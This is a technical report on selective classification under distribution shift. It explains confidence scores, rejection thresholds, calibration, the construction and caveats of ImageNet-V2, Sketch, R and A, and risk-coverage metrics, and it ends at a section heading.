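# Selective classification under distribution shift on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A

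## What an abstaining classifier does and what a change of images can break

Selective classification lets a machine-learning classifier withhold an answer that is likely to be wrong. For example, a neural network that learned to name objects from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, might receive a pencil sketch of a tiger. An ordinary classifier has to pick one of the 1,000 names for any image, and may well call the sketch a zebra. A selective classifier pairs the same network with a rule that accepts or withholds each prediction, so a person can label the sketch if the prediction is withheld. People usually set up this rule using photographs too, so it may not work on sketches.

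### From logits to an accepted answer

The rule needs a number to act on. For each image the network computes one raw score per class, and these raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, softmax gives about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network predicts the class with the largest value, which is called the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and is 0.84 here. MSP is the standard confidence score, but any number $s(x)$ computed for an image $x$ could serve as one. The selective classifier accepts the prediction if $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$ and abstains otherwise.

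Two quantities describe the result, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, carried both over to modern networks. Coverage is the share of images on which the classifier answers. Selective risk is the error rate among the answers it gives. For $N$ test images with predictions $\hat{y}_i$ and true classes $y_i$,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[s(x_i) > t], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \neq y_i]\,\mathbb{1}[s(x_i) > t]}{\sum_{i} \mathbb{1}[s(x_i) > t]}$$

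where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Here are ten invented images, sorted by MSP:

| Image | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Prediction | right | right | right | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

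A classifier that answers on all ten images makes four errors, a risk of 40%. At a threshold of 0.6 it answers on A to G, so coverage is 7/10 and selective risk is 2/7, or 29%. At 0.8 it answers on A to E, so coverage is 5/10 and selective risk is 1/5, or 20%.

Raising the threshold usually lowers the risk, but not always. At 0.85 the classifier abstains on image E, which it had right, but still answers on image D, which it had wrong, so the risk rises back to 1/4. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) shows that this can happen on a large scale in real networks. EfficientNet-V2-XL is an accurate ImageNet classifier, but its selective risk under MSP does not fall below 5% at any threshold, and at low coverage the risk gets worse as the threshold rises, because too many of its wrong answers are among its most confident.

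### Chow's rule and its premise

The case for thresholding the top probability goes back to C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which derives the best possible rejection rule. If the classifier's stated probabilities are the true ones, the top probability $p$ is the chance that its answer is right. With a loss of 1 for an error and $\varepsilon$ for an abstention, answering has an expected loss of $1-p$. Chow's rule is therefore to answer exactly when $p > 1 - \varepsilon$.

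Many users cannot assign a numerical penalty to an abstention. They instead want to keep the error rate under some level or get an answer on at least some share of the images. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that both goals lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, which accepts the predictions with the lowest chance of error, up to a cut-off. If, for example, a classifier answers on an image where it has a 0.6 chance of being right and abstains on one where it has a 0.8 chance, swapping the two keeps coverage the same and lowers the expected number of errors by 0.2. When no such swap is left, the accepted images are the ones with the best chances of being right. This argument uses only the order of the chances, so any score that ranks the images in the same order works equally well.

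All of this depends on the premise about true probabilities, which no longer holds when the images change. Softmax outputs look like probabilities because they are positive and add up to 1. Training fits them to the labels of the training photographs, often poorly, and hardly constrains them for pencil drawings. The sketched tiger is still a tiger, so the true probabilities for that image have not changed, but the network that estimates them was trained on few or no images like it.

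Choosing a better threshold does not make up for bad probability estimates either. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, construct a two-class example in which the estimated probability is too high for one class and too low for the other wherever the two overlap. Any single threshold then accepts too much of the first class or rejects too much of the second, so none gives the optimal decisions. They propose a separate threshold for each class and report better accuracy on satellite-style images of farmland at every rejection rate up to 20%. The constructed example holds without this experiment, which is weak support because they tuned the thresholds on the same pixels they scored, giving five adjustable thresholds an obvious advantage over one.

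### What can break, and what can survive

A shift can do damage in three places, and it helps to keep them apart because they call for different tests and different repairs.

- **Image ordering.** Does a given confidence score still place correct answers above wrong ones?
- **Score ordering.** Does the confidence score that did best on ordinary photographs still do best among the available scores?
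- **Threshold.** Does a cut-off set on ordinary photographs still deliver the error rate it promised?

In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compared real selective classifiers with a perfect one that accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. They tested on small photographs with artificial corruptions of increasing severity, and on tissue scans from a hospital absent from the training data. The real classifiers fell further below the perfect one as the shift became more severe. Some of that shortfall probably comes from lower accuracy, because the gap they measured grows with a classifier's error rate even when its confidence score sorts right answers from wrong ones just as well. Distinguishing the effect of lower accuracy from that of worse sorting requires a metric that corrects for accuracy.

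Which confidence score works best can change with the images, even when every score remains useful. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) tested a version of CLIP, a model that matches images to written class names. One of their scores compares an image's distance from training images that the model had classified correctly with its distance from those it had got wrong. Another is the logit margin, the top logit minus the second. On a scale where 0 is a perfect ordering of predictions and 1 a random one, the distance score was slightly better on clean images (those from the original ImageNet validation set), with 0.230 against the logit margin's 0.246. When the test set pooled clean images with the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R, the distance score got 0.237 and the logit margin 0.122. Choosing between the two scores by their results on clean images would therefore have led to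 the worse choice for the pooled set. The shift may not be the whole reason, since ImageNet-R covers only some of the 1,000 classes and the model was choosing from a shorter list.

The threshold is the most fragile of the three. Geifman and El-Yaniv gave an algorithm that chooses a threshold from a labelled sample and bounds the resulting error rate with high probability. On ImageNet, it guaranteed an error of at most 2% with 99.9% probability while the network answered on almost 60% of the images, counting an answer as right when the true class was among the network's top five. The proof assumes that the sample and the later images come from the same distribution, so the guarantee doesn't apply when a threshold chosen on photographs is used on sketches.

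A threshold chosen to meet a target error rate can miss that target when the mix of images changes, even if every probability is correct. Suppose that MSP is exactly right for every image and that the threshold is 0.75. Among the accepted clean images, nine in ten have an MSP of 0.99 and the rest have 0.80, so selective risk is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20, or 2.9%. If the images become harder and the accepted ones split evenly between 0.99 and 0.80, selective risk rises to 10.5%, although the probabilities are still correct and still rank the images as well as possible. A threshold chosen from the penalty for abstaining would have stayed correct, because Chow's $1-\varepsilon$ does not depend on the mix.

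In one case reported by Cattelan and Silva, the threshold had to move, but the ordering remained good enough to use. With every prediction accepted, a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, classified 80.8% of clean images correctly and 69.8% of the images in ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set. Abstaining on the ImageNet-V2 images with the lowest MSP, about a quarter of the set, brought accuracy on the rest back to 80.8%. Cattelan and Silva found this threshold using the new images' labels, which a user in the field would not normally have.

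### Calibration is a different property from ordering

A score is perfectly calibrated if, at every level, it equals the fraction of answers that are right, so that 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are right. A poorly calibrated score can still rank right answers above wrong ones. Suppose a network gives six sketches MSPs of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.94, and gets the first three right and the last three wrong. The calibration is very poor, because the average score is 0.965 and the accuracy is 50%, but the ranking is perfect, and a threshold of 0.965 accepts all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The poor calibration does harm when the threshold is carried over from photographs, since a threshold of 0.9 would accept all six answers.

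If each of the six sketches instead gets a score of 0.5, the score is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which predictions to accept.

Correcting the probabilities afterwards may therefore not improve abstention at all. Rabanser and Papernot point out that if a correction never changes which of two images has the higher score, the classifier accepts the same images as before at any given coverage. Temperature scaling, the most common correction, divides all logits by a constant before the softmax, which can change the order of the images. Suppose one image has one plausible alternative class, with a logit 1 below the top one, and a second image has three, each with a logit 2 below. Their MSPs are 0.73 and 0.71. Dividing the logits by 0.5 raises the MSPs to 0.88 and 0.95, so the second image now has the higher score. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of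 small photographs, temperature scaling clearly improved calibration but left selective performance about the same.

Reducing calibration error does not always improve selective classification, and some corrections can make it worse. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), histogram binning reduced calibration error the most but did not improve selective classification. It replaces the scores with a small set of values, perhaps ten, and the paper's explanation is that so few values cannot separate images finely. Heng and Soh's condition for MSP to be optimal is much stricter than ordinary calibration. It requires the stated probability to equal the chance of a correct answer for each individual image, while ordinary calibration requires only that the two agree on average over images with the same score.

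### Changed images and unknown classes

The sketched tiger looks unlike the training images but belongs to one of the training classes. This is covariate shift, which Heng and Soh illustrate with a classifier that learned to recognize cats from photographs and is then given paintings of cats. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) note in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* that if an image instead shows something outside the 1,000 classes, the classifier always errs, because it can only answer with a name from its list.

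A selective classifier should ideally abstain on all of 100 images from unknown classes, and a detector that recognises unfamiliar images would be enough for that. Given 100 sketches of which the network classifies 60 correctly, it should ideally answer on only those 60. A detector that flagged every sketch as unfamiliar would discard the 60 correct answers, and it would still not catch the network's mistakes on ordinary photographs. Abstaining well under covariate shift therefore requires judging whether the answer is right, and the strangeness of the image is at most a clue.

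Definitions of covariate shift vary in strictness. Heng and Soh require only that the set of classes stay the same. *Certify or Refuse* (2026), which deals with guarantees for thresholds, also requires that the relation between an image and its label stay the same, and sets a fixed limit on how many times more common any kind of image can be in the new data than in the old. Pencil drawings probably fail that last condition for a network trained on photographs, since the training set contains so few of them.

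The four ImageNet variants used to test selective classifiers are covariate shifts in the looser sense. ImageNet-V2 repeats the original collection procedure. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) describes ImageNet-Sketch as sketches, ImageNet-R as non-photographic renditions, and ImageNet-A as unaltered photographs that are hard for standard classifiers. Every image in the four datasets has a correct label among the original 1,000 classes.

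## Choosing the test images: ImageNet-V2, Sketch, R and A

The choice of test images affects both how many mistakes a classifier makes and what kind. A selective classifier may cope well with blurry or cluttered photographs and badly with cartoons. All four ImageNet variants use images that people found, mostly online. ImageNet-C, another common test set, instead adds artificial noise and blur to existing photographs. The four variants differ greatly in how their makers filtered the images.

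### ImageNet-V2

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, wanted to know whether years of tuning against one test set had produced classifiers that did well only on that set. They repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same site, Flickr, with a similar range of upload dates. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then saw grids of 48 candidate images for a class and selected the ones that showed it. The share of workers who selected an image is its selection frequency.

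ImageNet-V2 has three test sets drawn from the same pool of images, each with ten images for each of the 1,000 classes. MatchedFrequency approximates the distribution of selection frequencies in the original validation set, Threshold0.7 uses only images that at least 70% of workers selected, and TopImages uses the ten most-selected images in each class.

| Version | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original set |
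|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment. Recht and colleagues reviewed all three sets by hand to remove wrong labels, so the 14-point spread comes from how readily people recognise the object. In papers, "ImageNet-V2" with no version given usually refers to MatchedFrequency. Reports of abstention tests should name the version, because a threshold that holds on TopImages has been tested only on images easier than the originals.

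Ten thousand images are enough to measure overall accuracy to within about a percentage point, but abstention leaves fewer images for measuring selective risk. If a classifier answers on 20% of them and gets 5% of those wrong, the estimate is based on 100 errors among 2,000 images, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 6%. Ten images per class are far too few to test a separate threshold for each class.

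### The dispute over the V2 accuracy drop

Every classifier that Recht and colleagues tested did worse on MatchedFrequency than on the original test set. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, and that of the best network of the time fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Newer networks gained about 1.1 points on the new images for each point they gained on the original set, whereas overfitting to the original set should have made them gain less on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, probably because of small differences in how people had judged them. They could not rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every network's accuracy by the same amount.

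Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the extra difficulty to the matching step. Only about ten workers judged each image, so the measured selection frequencies were noisy. The paper compares this to matching fair coins with trick coins that always land heads. If every coin is flipped ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time and match the trick coins, but it will still land heads only half the time in later flips. The Flickr pool probably held more doubtful images than ImageNet, which people had already filtered. A Flickr image with a measured frequency of 0.75 was therefore more likely than an ImageNet image with the same frequency to be a doubtful image that had scored too high by chance.

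New measurements by Engstrom and colleagues fit this account. They showed images from both sets to 40 workers per image, and the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for V2. They also repeated the matching on the original data with five workers per image instead of ten, which should worsen the bias, and the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points. Their preferred correction left only 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained. Two simpler corrections left 5.7 and 4.6 points, so all three explain at least half of the drop.

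Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, attribute much of the drop to photographs that show several objects. If a photograph shows a laptop on a desk and the official label is "laptop", ordinary scoring counts "desk" as an error. They scored 315 networks by letting each one name as many classes as the image had valid labels, and the gap between the two sets shrank substantially. However, the number of such photographs alone cannot explain most of the drop. An earlier study they cite found several valid labels on 30.0% of the original images and 34.4% of the V2 images, in hand-labelled samples of 1,000 from each set. Even if networks got every such image wrong and every other image right, the 4.4-point difference would lower accuracy by only 4.4 points. The rest of the drop would need another cause, such as the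 multi-object photographs in V2 being harder than those in the original set.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), co-written by three of the four people who built V2, gives a reason to keep treating the drop as a weakness of the classifiers. It cites an experiment in which people classified the original images and V2 about equally well, so a good enough classifier should too. This is good evidence that wrong labels are not the main problem. It doesn't refute Engstrom and colleagues, because a careful person can name an object that hurried workers often skip. V2 could be somewhat harder than the original set and still reduce accuracy more for networks than for people.

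For abstention, V2 therefore tests the effect of a small change in the mix of easy and hard photographs. A good confidence score should reflect some of the added difficulty. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku et al., 2024) describes an evaluation that accounted for the networks' uncertainty and found a smaller accuracy drop than the original 11 to 14%. If a threshold misses its target on V2, the cause is probably a larger share of hard photographs, and the result is little help in predicting performance on drawings or other unfamiliar kinds of image.

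### ImageNet-Sketch

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, built ImageNet-Sketch to test whether a network recognises the overall shape of an object or relies on local details such as texture. They searched Google Images for black-and-white results for "sketch of" followed by each class name. They took 100 results per class and deleted irrelevant images and images of similar but different classes. The finished set has 50,000 images, 50 for each of the 1,000 classes, and matches the original validation set in size and classes. A classifier can therefore use the same class list on both sets, and any difference in its abstention comes from the images.

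The cleaning left some classes with fewer than 50 images, so Wang and colleagues filled them out with flipped and rotated copies. In *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues reused the drawings for ImageNet-R and had to leave out mirrored duplicates, completely black images and a wrongly collected "pirate ship" class.

These faults matter more to a selective classifier than their number suggests. A network will usually give a drawing and its mirror image similar confidence, so one confident mistake can count twice, and the set provides less independent evidence than 50,000 distinct drawings would. On a black image, the only sensible response is to abstain. The faulty class makes up 0.1% of the set, but if a classifier answers on 5,000 drawings that include all 50 from that class, wrong labels alone could add a percentage point to its selective risk. All three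 kinds of image are easy to remove before testing.

### ImageNet-R

Annotators for the original ImageNet were told to accept only photographs, not paintings or drawings. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-R from the kinds of images those instructions excluded. It has 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 classes, including cartoons, origami, embroidery, tattoos, sculptures and toys. Most came from Flickr searches such as "lighthouse cartoon". Mechanical Turk workers picked out the images that showed the class, and graduate students then checked that each had one correct label.

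ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of clean images from these 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions. Its roughly 10,800 correct and 19,200 wrong answers on the renditions are enough to compare how well different confidence scores separate the two. The variety of styles is useful, but a single figure for the whole set can hide a threshold that works for sculptures but fails for tattoos.

ImageNet-R includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so results on the two are not independent. If a confidence score does well on both, part of the agreement comes from the shared images.

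A network trained on more than ImageNet may already be familiar with images like those in either set. Taori and colleagues found that several networks trained on a billion Instagram images did much better than others on both sets, and warned that the Instagram images may include renditions. If a network has already learned from many cartoons and drawings, good abstention on ImageNet-R is weak evidence that it will abstain well on images that are new to it.

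### ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A consists of ordinary photographs that fooled a particular network. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded images for 200 classes from iNaturalist, a site where people post pictures of wildlife, and from Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. They then filtered them in four steps:

1. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each image, and deleted the image if any crop got the right answer.
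2. They deleted the image if either network gave the correct class a probability above 15%.
3. They allowed each particular confusion, such as a Persian cat taken for a lynx, at most 15 times.
4. They chose clear images of a single class by hand.

The filtering for ImageNet-A was severe. In the dragonfly class, 81,413 photographs fell to 8,925 after running the networks, then to 1,452 after limiting repeated confusions, and the final selection kept 80. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images in total. Graduate students classified about 90% of them correctly, so most are still recognisable to people.

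The two filtering networks classify none of these images correctly, so a confidence score has no right answers to rank above the wrong ones. A newly trained ResNet-50 did hardly better, with 2.17% correct, or about 163 images. Even a perfect selector, one that accepted all 163 before any error, could answer on only 171 images, a coverage of 2.3%, while keeping selective risk at or below 5%. Any real selector for this network would score very badly, mostly because there are so few correct answers to accept.

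Other networks of the period also did poorly on these images. DenseNet-121, which has a different design, got 2.16% right, and the older AlexNet got 1.77%. Larger and newer designs did better, up to 28.2% for DeiT-base, a vision transformer, which is a type of network without the convolutions used in ResNet. A perfect selector for DeiT-base could reach almost 30% coverage at the same 5% risk, so the test begins to distinguish good confidence scores from bad ones.

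The 15% rule distorts ImageNet-A more subtly, by removing photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified while giving the correct class a probability above 15%. These mistakes should be the easiest to detect with a confidence score. For ResNet-50 and its close relatives, ImageNet-A therefore probably contains a smaller share of low-confidence errors than an ordinary collection of difficult photographs.

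### Scoring over 200 classes or 1,000

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each cover a different set of 200 ImageNet classes. The classes were chosen to be hard to confuse, so that an error would be a serious one. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle is plainly a failure, whereas even people find it difficult to tell a Norwich terrier from a Norfolk terrier. A network trained on ImageNet still produces 1,000 logits, so the tester has to decide what to do with the other 800.

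ImageNet-R's 200 classes include "tiger" and "zebra" but not "tiger cat", a striped domestic cat. Suppose that, for a painting of a tiger, the network's logits are 6 for tiger cat, 5 for tiger and 3 for zebra, with the rest low enough to ignore.

| | All 1,000 classes | Only ImageNet-R's 200 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger cat | 0.71 | removed |
| Tiger | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| Zebra | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Prediction | tiger cat (wrong) | tiger (right) |
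| MSP | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Logit margin | 1 | 2 |

With an MSP threshold of 0.8, the same network abstains on the same painting when it uses all 1,000 classes but answers correctly when it uses only 200.

Removing classes can't make a right answer wrong, because a true class with the highest of 1,000 logits also has the highest of the remaining 200. Accuracy therefore can't fall, but selective risk can increase. If the painting had shown a zebra and the network had produced the same logits, it would have abstained when choosing from 1,000 classes but answered "tiger" with a confidence of 0.88 when choosing from 200.

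The clean images also need to be restricted to the classes in the shifted test set. ResNet-50 is 92.1% accurate on clean images from ImageNet-R's 200 classes and 36.1% accurate on ImageNet-R, a drop of 56 points. Using the full validation set, where it is about 76% accurate, would understate the drop as 40 points. Taori and colleagues used clean images from matching classes for both R and A, and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) restricts both the ImageNet-R images and the clean images to the 200 classes.

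The shorter list better isolates the effect of the new images, while the full list suits a test of a classifier that will have to choose among all 1,000 classes in use. A threshold set with one list should not be used with the other, because removing classes can raise the MSP of an unchanged prediction but never lower it. Restricting the logits to 200 classes is also a different procedure from fine-tuning the network on those classes, so researchers should state which they used. Hendrycks and colleagues used one network of each kind in their ImageNet-A filter.

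### Accuracy at release and since

The early figures show how differently the four sets have aged:

- **ImageNet-V2.** The best network at release got 72.2%, or 10.7 points below its accuracy on clean images. In 2020 Taori and colleagues reported a drop of 7.5 points for EfficientNet-L2, which had learned from 300 million additional images.
- **ImageNet-Sketch.** AlexNet got 12.0% at release, and the best training method in the same paper raised that to 15.0%.
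- **ImageNet-R.** ResNet-50 got 36.1% at release. The best network without extra training data in Taori and colleagues' tests the same year got 57.8%.
- **ImageNet-A.** The newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.2%, and DeiT-base later got 28.2%.

These results date from about 2019 to 2021. The best networks of 2025 and 2026 are much stronger, so the results are a poor guide to what a current classifier would score. Anyone testing one should measure its accuracy on each set before interpreting its abstention.

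ImageNet-A has probably changed the most in character. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on the matching clean images were close to random guessing on ImageNet-A, but above that level each further point of clean accuracy brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Scores also rose quickly on Swag, a test of commonsense inference built by similar filtering. The best model scored 59% when Swag came out, and BERT scored 86% two months later, about level with a human expert.

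ImageNet-A is therefore best described as adversarial for ResNet-50 and similar networks. For a much stronger network, it is a collection of difficult photographs, and the abstention test becomes more informative because there are enough correct answers to accept. It still isn't a fair sample of difficult photographs, because the images were selected using one old network's mistakes.

### Label errors and very low risks

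A selective classifier that aims for a risk of 1% or 2% needs labels with an error rate lower than that. Anzaku and colleagues cite a review of the best ImageNet classifiers in which nearly half of the apparent errors were correct names for objects that the official label had missed. If a classifier answers on 1,000 images and makes 20 apparent errors, ten of which are valid answers, its real selective risk is 1%, but the risk measured with the official labels is 2%. A tester who raises the threshold to remove those ten apparent errors would discard correct answers.

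A network can also have low confidence in a correct prediction when the photograph has several valid labels. If it gives "laptop" 0.48 and "desk" 0.46, the MSP is low and the logit margin is almost zero, although either answer would be right.

Testers can solve part of this problem by recomputing selective risk with sets of valid labels, which exist for both the original validation images and ImageNet-V2. For the original images, *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) follows the common procedure of discarding problematic images and counting a prediction as right if annotators marked it correct or unclear. Counting unclear predictions as right lowers the measured risk, so a careful test would report the risk with and without that credit.

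Graduate students checked ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A for images with more than one valid label, so this problem is less likely there. But people still misclassified about one in ten ImageNet-A images. Some of a strong network's remaining errors on that set may therefore come from questionable images, so small differences between selective classifiers at very low risk deserve little weight.

The following table matches each set to the abstention question it suits best.

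| Test set | Size | Question it can answer | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (MatchedFrequency) | 10,000 images, 1,000 classes | Does a threshold set on clean images still meet its target when photographs become somewhat harder? | Many images have several valid labels, and the cause of the accuracy drop is in dispute. |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 images, 1,000 classes | Does a confidence score still put right answers first when colour and most texture are gone? | Remove duplicates, black images and the faulty class first. |
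| ImageNet-R | 30,000 images, 200 classes | Does the best score on clean images remain the best across many artistic styles? | Use clean images from the same 200 classes, and don't count Sketch as independent confirmation. |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 images, 200 classes | Can a network stronger than ResNet-50 recognise its own mistakes on misleading photographs? | ResNet-50 and similar networks have almost no right answers to accept. |

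## Measuring abstention when accuracy has also fallen

When accuracy falls as far as ResNet-50's does on ImageNet-R, selective risk rises at most levels of coverage, even if the confidence score separates correct predictions from incorrect ones as well as before. The usual summary metrics vary in how well they distinguish lower accuracy from worse separation, and some do so poorly.

### Building the risk-coverage curve

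When the ten invented images A to J from the start of the report are sorted by MSP from highest to lowest, the errors are in 4th, 7th, 9th and 10th place. The curve shows the error rate when only the most confident prediction is accepted, then the top two, and so on.

| Predictions accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
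| Selective risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. Its right-hand end is the classifier's ordinary error rate, here 40%.

Images with equal scores have to enter the curve together, or its shape depends, sometimes heavily, on how the software breaks ties. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) matched 12,741 mentions of diseases to entries in a medical dictionary, and 808 of them were tied at the cut-off for 10% coverage. MSP can also produce ties when a network is so confident that many probabilities round to 1.

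### AURC and the best possible ordering

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, summarised the curve by the area under it. If $R_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ most confident predictions,

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

This is 0.189 for the ten images. A classifier can have a lower AURC because it is more accurate or because it orders its predictions better, and distribution shift usually changes both accuracy and ordering.

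The lowest AURC that any confidence score could achieve shows how much is due to accuracy alone. Suppose a classifier has error rate $r$ and its score places every right answer above every wrong one. Up to a coverage of $1-r$, it accepts only right answers and the risk is zero. At any higher coverage $c$, the accepted share $c$ contains all the right answers, a share of $1-r$, so the risk is $1-(1-r)/c$. The area is therefore

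$$\text{AURC}^{*} = \int_{1-r}^{1}\left(1-\frac{1-r}{c}\right)dc = r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

A random ordering has an expected risk of $r$ at every coverage, so its AURC is simply $r$.

| Error rate | AURC of a perfect ordering | AURC of a random ordering | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.021 | 0.20 | 0.179 |
| 0.60 | 0.233 | 0.60 | 0.367 |
| 0.98 | 0.902 | 0.98 | 0.078 |

The last row is roughly the situation of ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A. Every ordering from random to perfect has an AURC between 0.90 and 0.98, so AURC barely changes with the quality of the confidence score. Even a perfect score at 60% error has a higher AURC than a random one at 20% error. AURC can still compare two scores for the same network on the same images, because $r$ is the same for both, but it can't show whether a score has got worse between clean and shifted images.

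The integral is an approximation for large test sets. For ten images with four errors it gives 0.094, while averaging the ten risks of the perfect ordering gives 0.113. On 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, Geifman and colleagues found that the two agreed to within 0.00002.

### Excess AURC and NAURC

To compare results across problems, Geifman and colleagues subtracted the perfect ordering's area, which gives the excess AURC:

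$$\text{E-AURC} = \text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^{*}$$

Excess AURC is zero for a perfect confidence score at any accuracy, but for a random score it varies with the error rate. The last column of the table above lists the random score's excess, which is 0.179 at 20% error, 0.367 at 60% and 0.078 at 98%. Comparing excess AURC across error rates would therefore make a random score look best on the hardest images. Its excess is largest at an error rate of 63%, which is almost exactly ResNet-50's error rate on ImageNet-R.

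Cattelan and Silva proposed dividing by the random score's excess, which gives the normalised AURC:

$$\text{NAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^{*}}{r - \text{AURC}^{*}}$$

This puts a perfect ordering at 0 and a random one at 1. The ten images get 0.26. Cattelan and Silva argue for rescaling because an AURC of 0.05 is no better than random for a classifier with 5% error but perfect for a much less accurate one (about 30% error, by the formula above). *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules, also uses this formula to separate the quality of the score from the error rate, and calls the result relative AURC.

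The separation is incomplete because NAURC fixes the two ends of the scale but not the points between them. For example, an invented score might sort right answers from wrong ones equally well at every error rate, so that whenever a fraction $f$ of the wrong answers exceed a threshold, a fraction $f^{1/4}$ of the right answers do too. Only the proportion of right and wrong answers then changes with the error rate.

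| Error rate | AURC | Excess AURC | NAURC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.068 | 0.047 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.344 | 0.111 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 0.98 | 0.939 | 0.037 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

NAURC rises from 0.26 to 0.48 although the ordering has not changed. Cattelan and Silva found that NAURC was clearly worse on ImageNet-V2 than on clean images for all 84 ImageNet classifiers they measured, and that the two values had an almost perfectly linear relationship (a correlation of 0.983). They attribute the worsening to the drop in accuracy. The invented score shows that NAURC can worsen without any damage to the ordering, but it doesn't prove that these classifiers' orderings were undamaged.

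### AUROC and what it leaves out

AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. With $n_+$ right and $n_-$ wrong answers,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i\ \text{right}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}\left(\mathbb{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s_i = s_j]\right)$$

The ten images give 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 20 of them, so AUROC is 0.83. Adding a second copy of every wrong answer would lower accuracy but leave AUROC at 0.83. AUROC is therefore the best of these metrics for testing whether a score still ranks right answers above wrong ones when accuracy has fallen.

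AUROC does not measure whether the resulting classifier is usable. With the invented score above, a classifier with 20% error can answer on 50% of images while keeping selective risk at 5%. At 98% error and the same AUROC of 0.80, it can answer on only 0.2%, or about 16 of ImageNet-A's 7,500 images.

AUROC also doesn't show where on the curve the errors fall. Suppose ten predictions include two errors. Score P ranks the errors first and last, and score Q ranks them fifth and sixth. Both have an AUROC of 0.5, but P has an AURC of 0.30 and Q has 0.15. Q is better at 40% coverage, where it makes no errors, but P is better at 80% coverage, with a risk of 12.5% against Q's 25%. Cattelan and Silva warn that when two curves cross like this, AURC can't show which score suits a particular use. Rabanser and Papernot note that choosing methods by AUROC can favour ones that are not best at selective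 classification.

AUROC is also imprecise when a model gets few images right. The retrained ResNet-50 got about 163 ImageNet-A images right. Under a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.80 on that set would have a 95% interval of about ±0.04, which is wider than many of the differences in AUROC between confidence scores.

### The case against AURC

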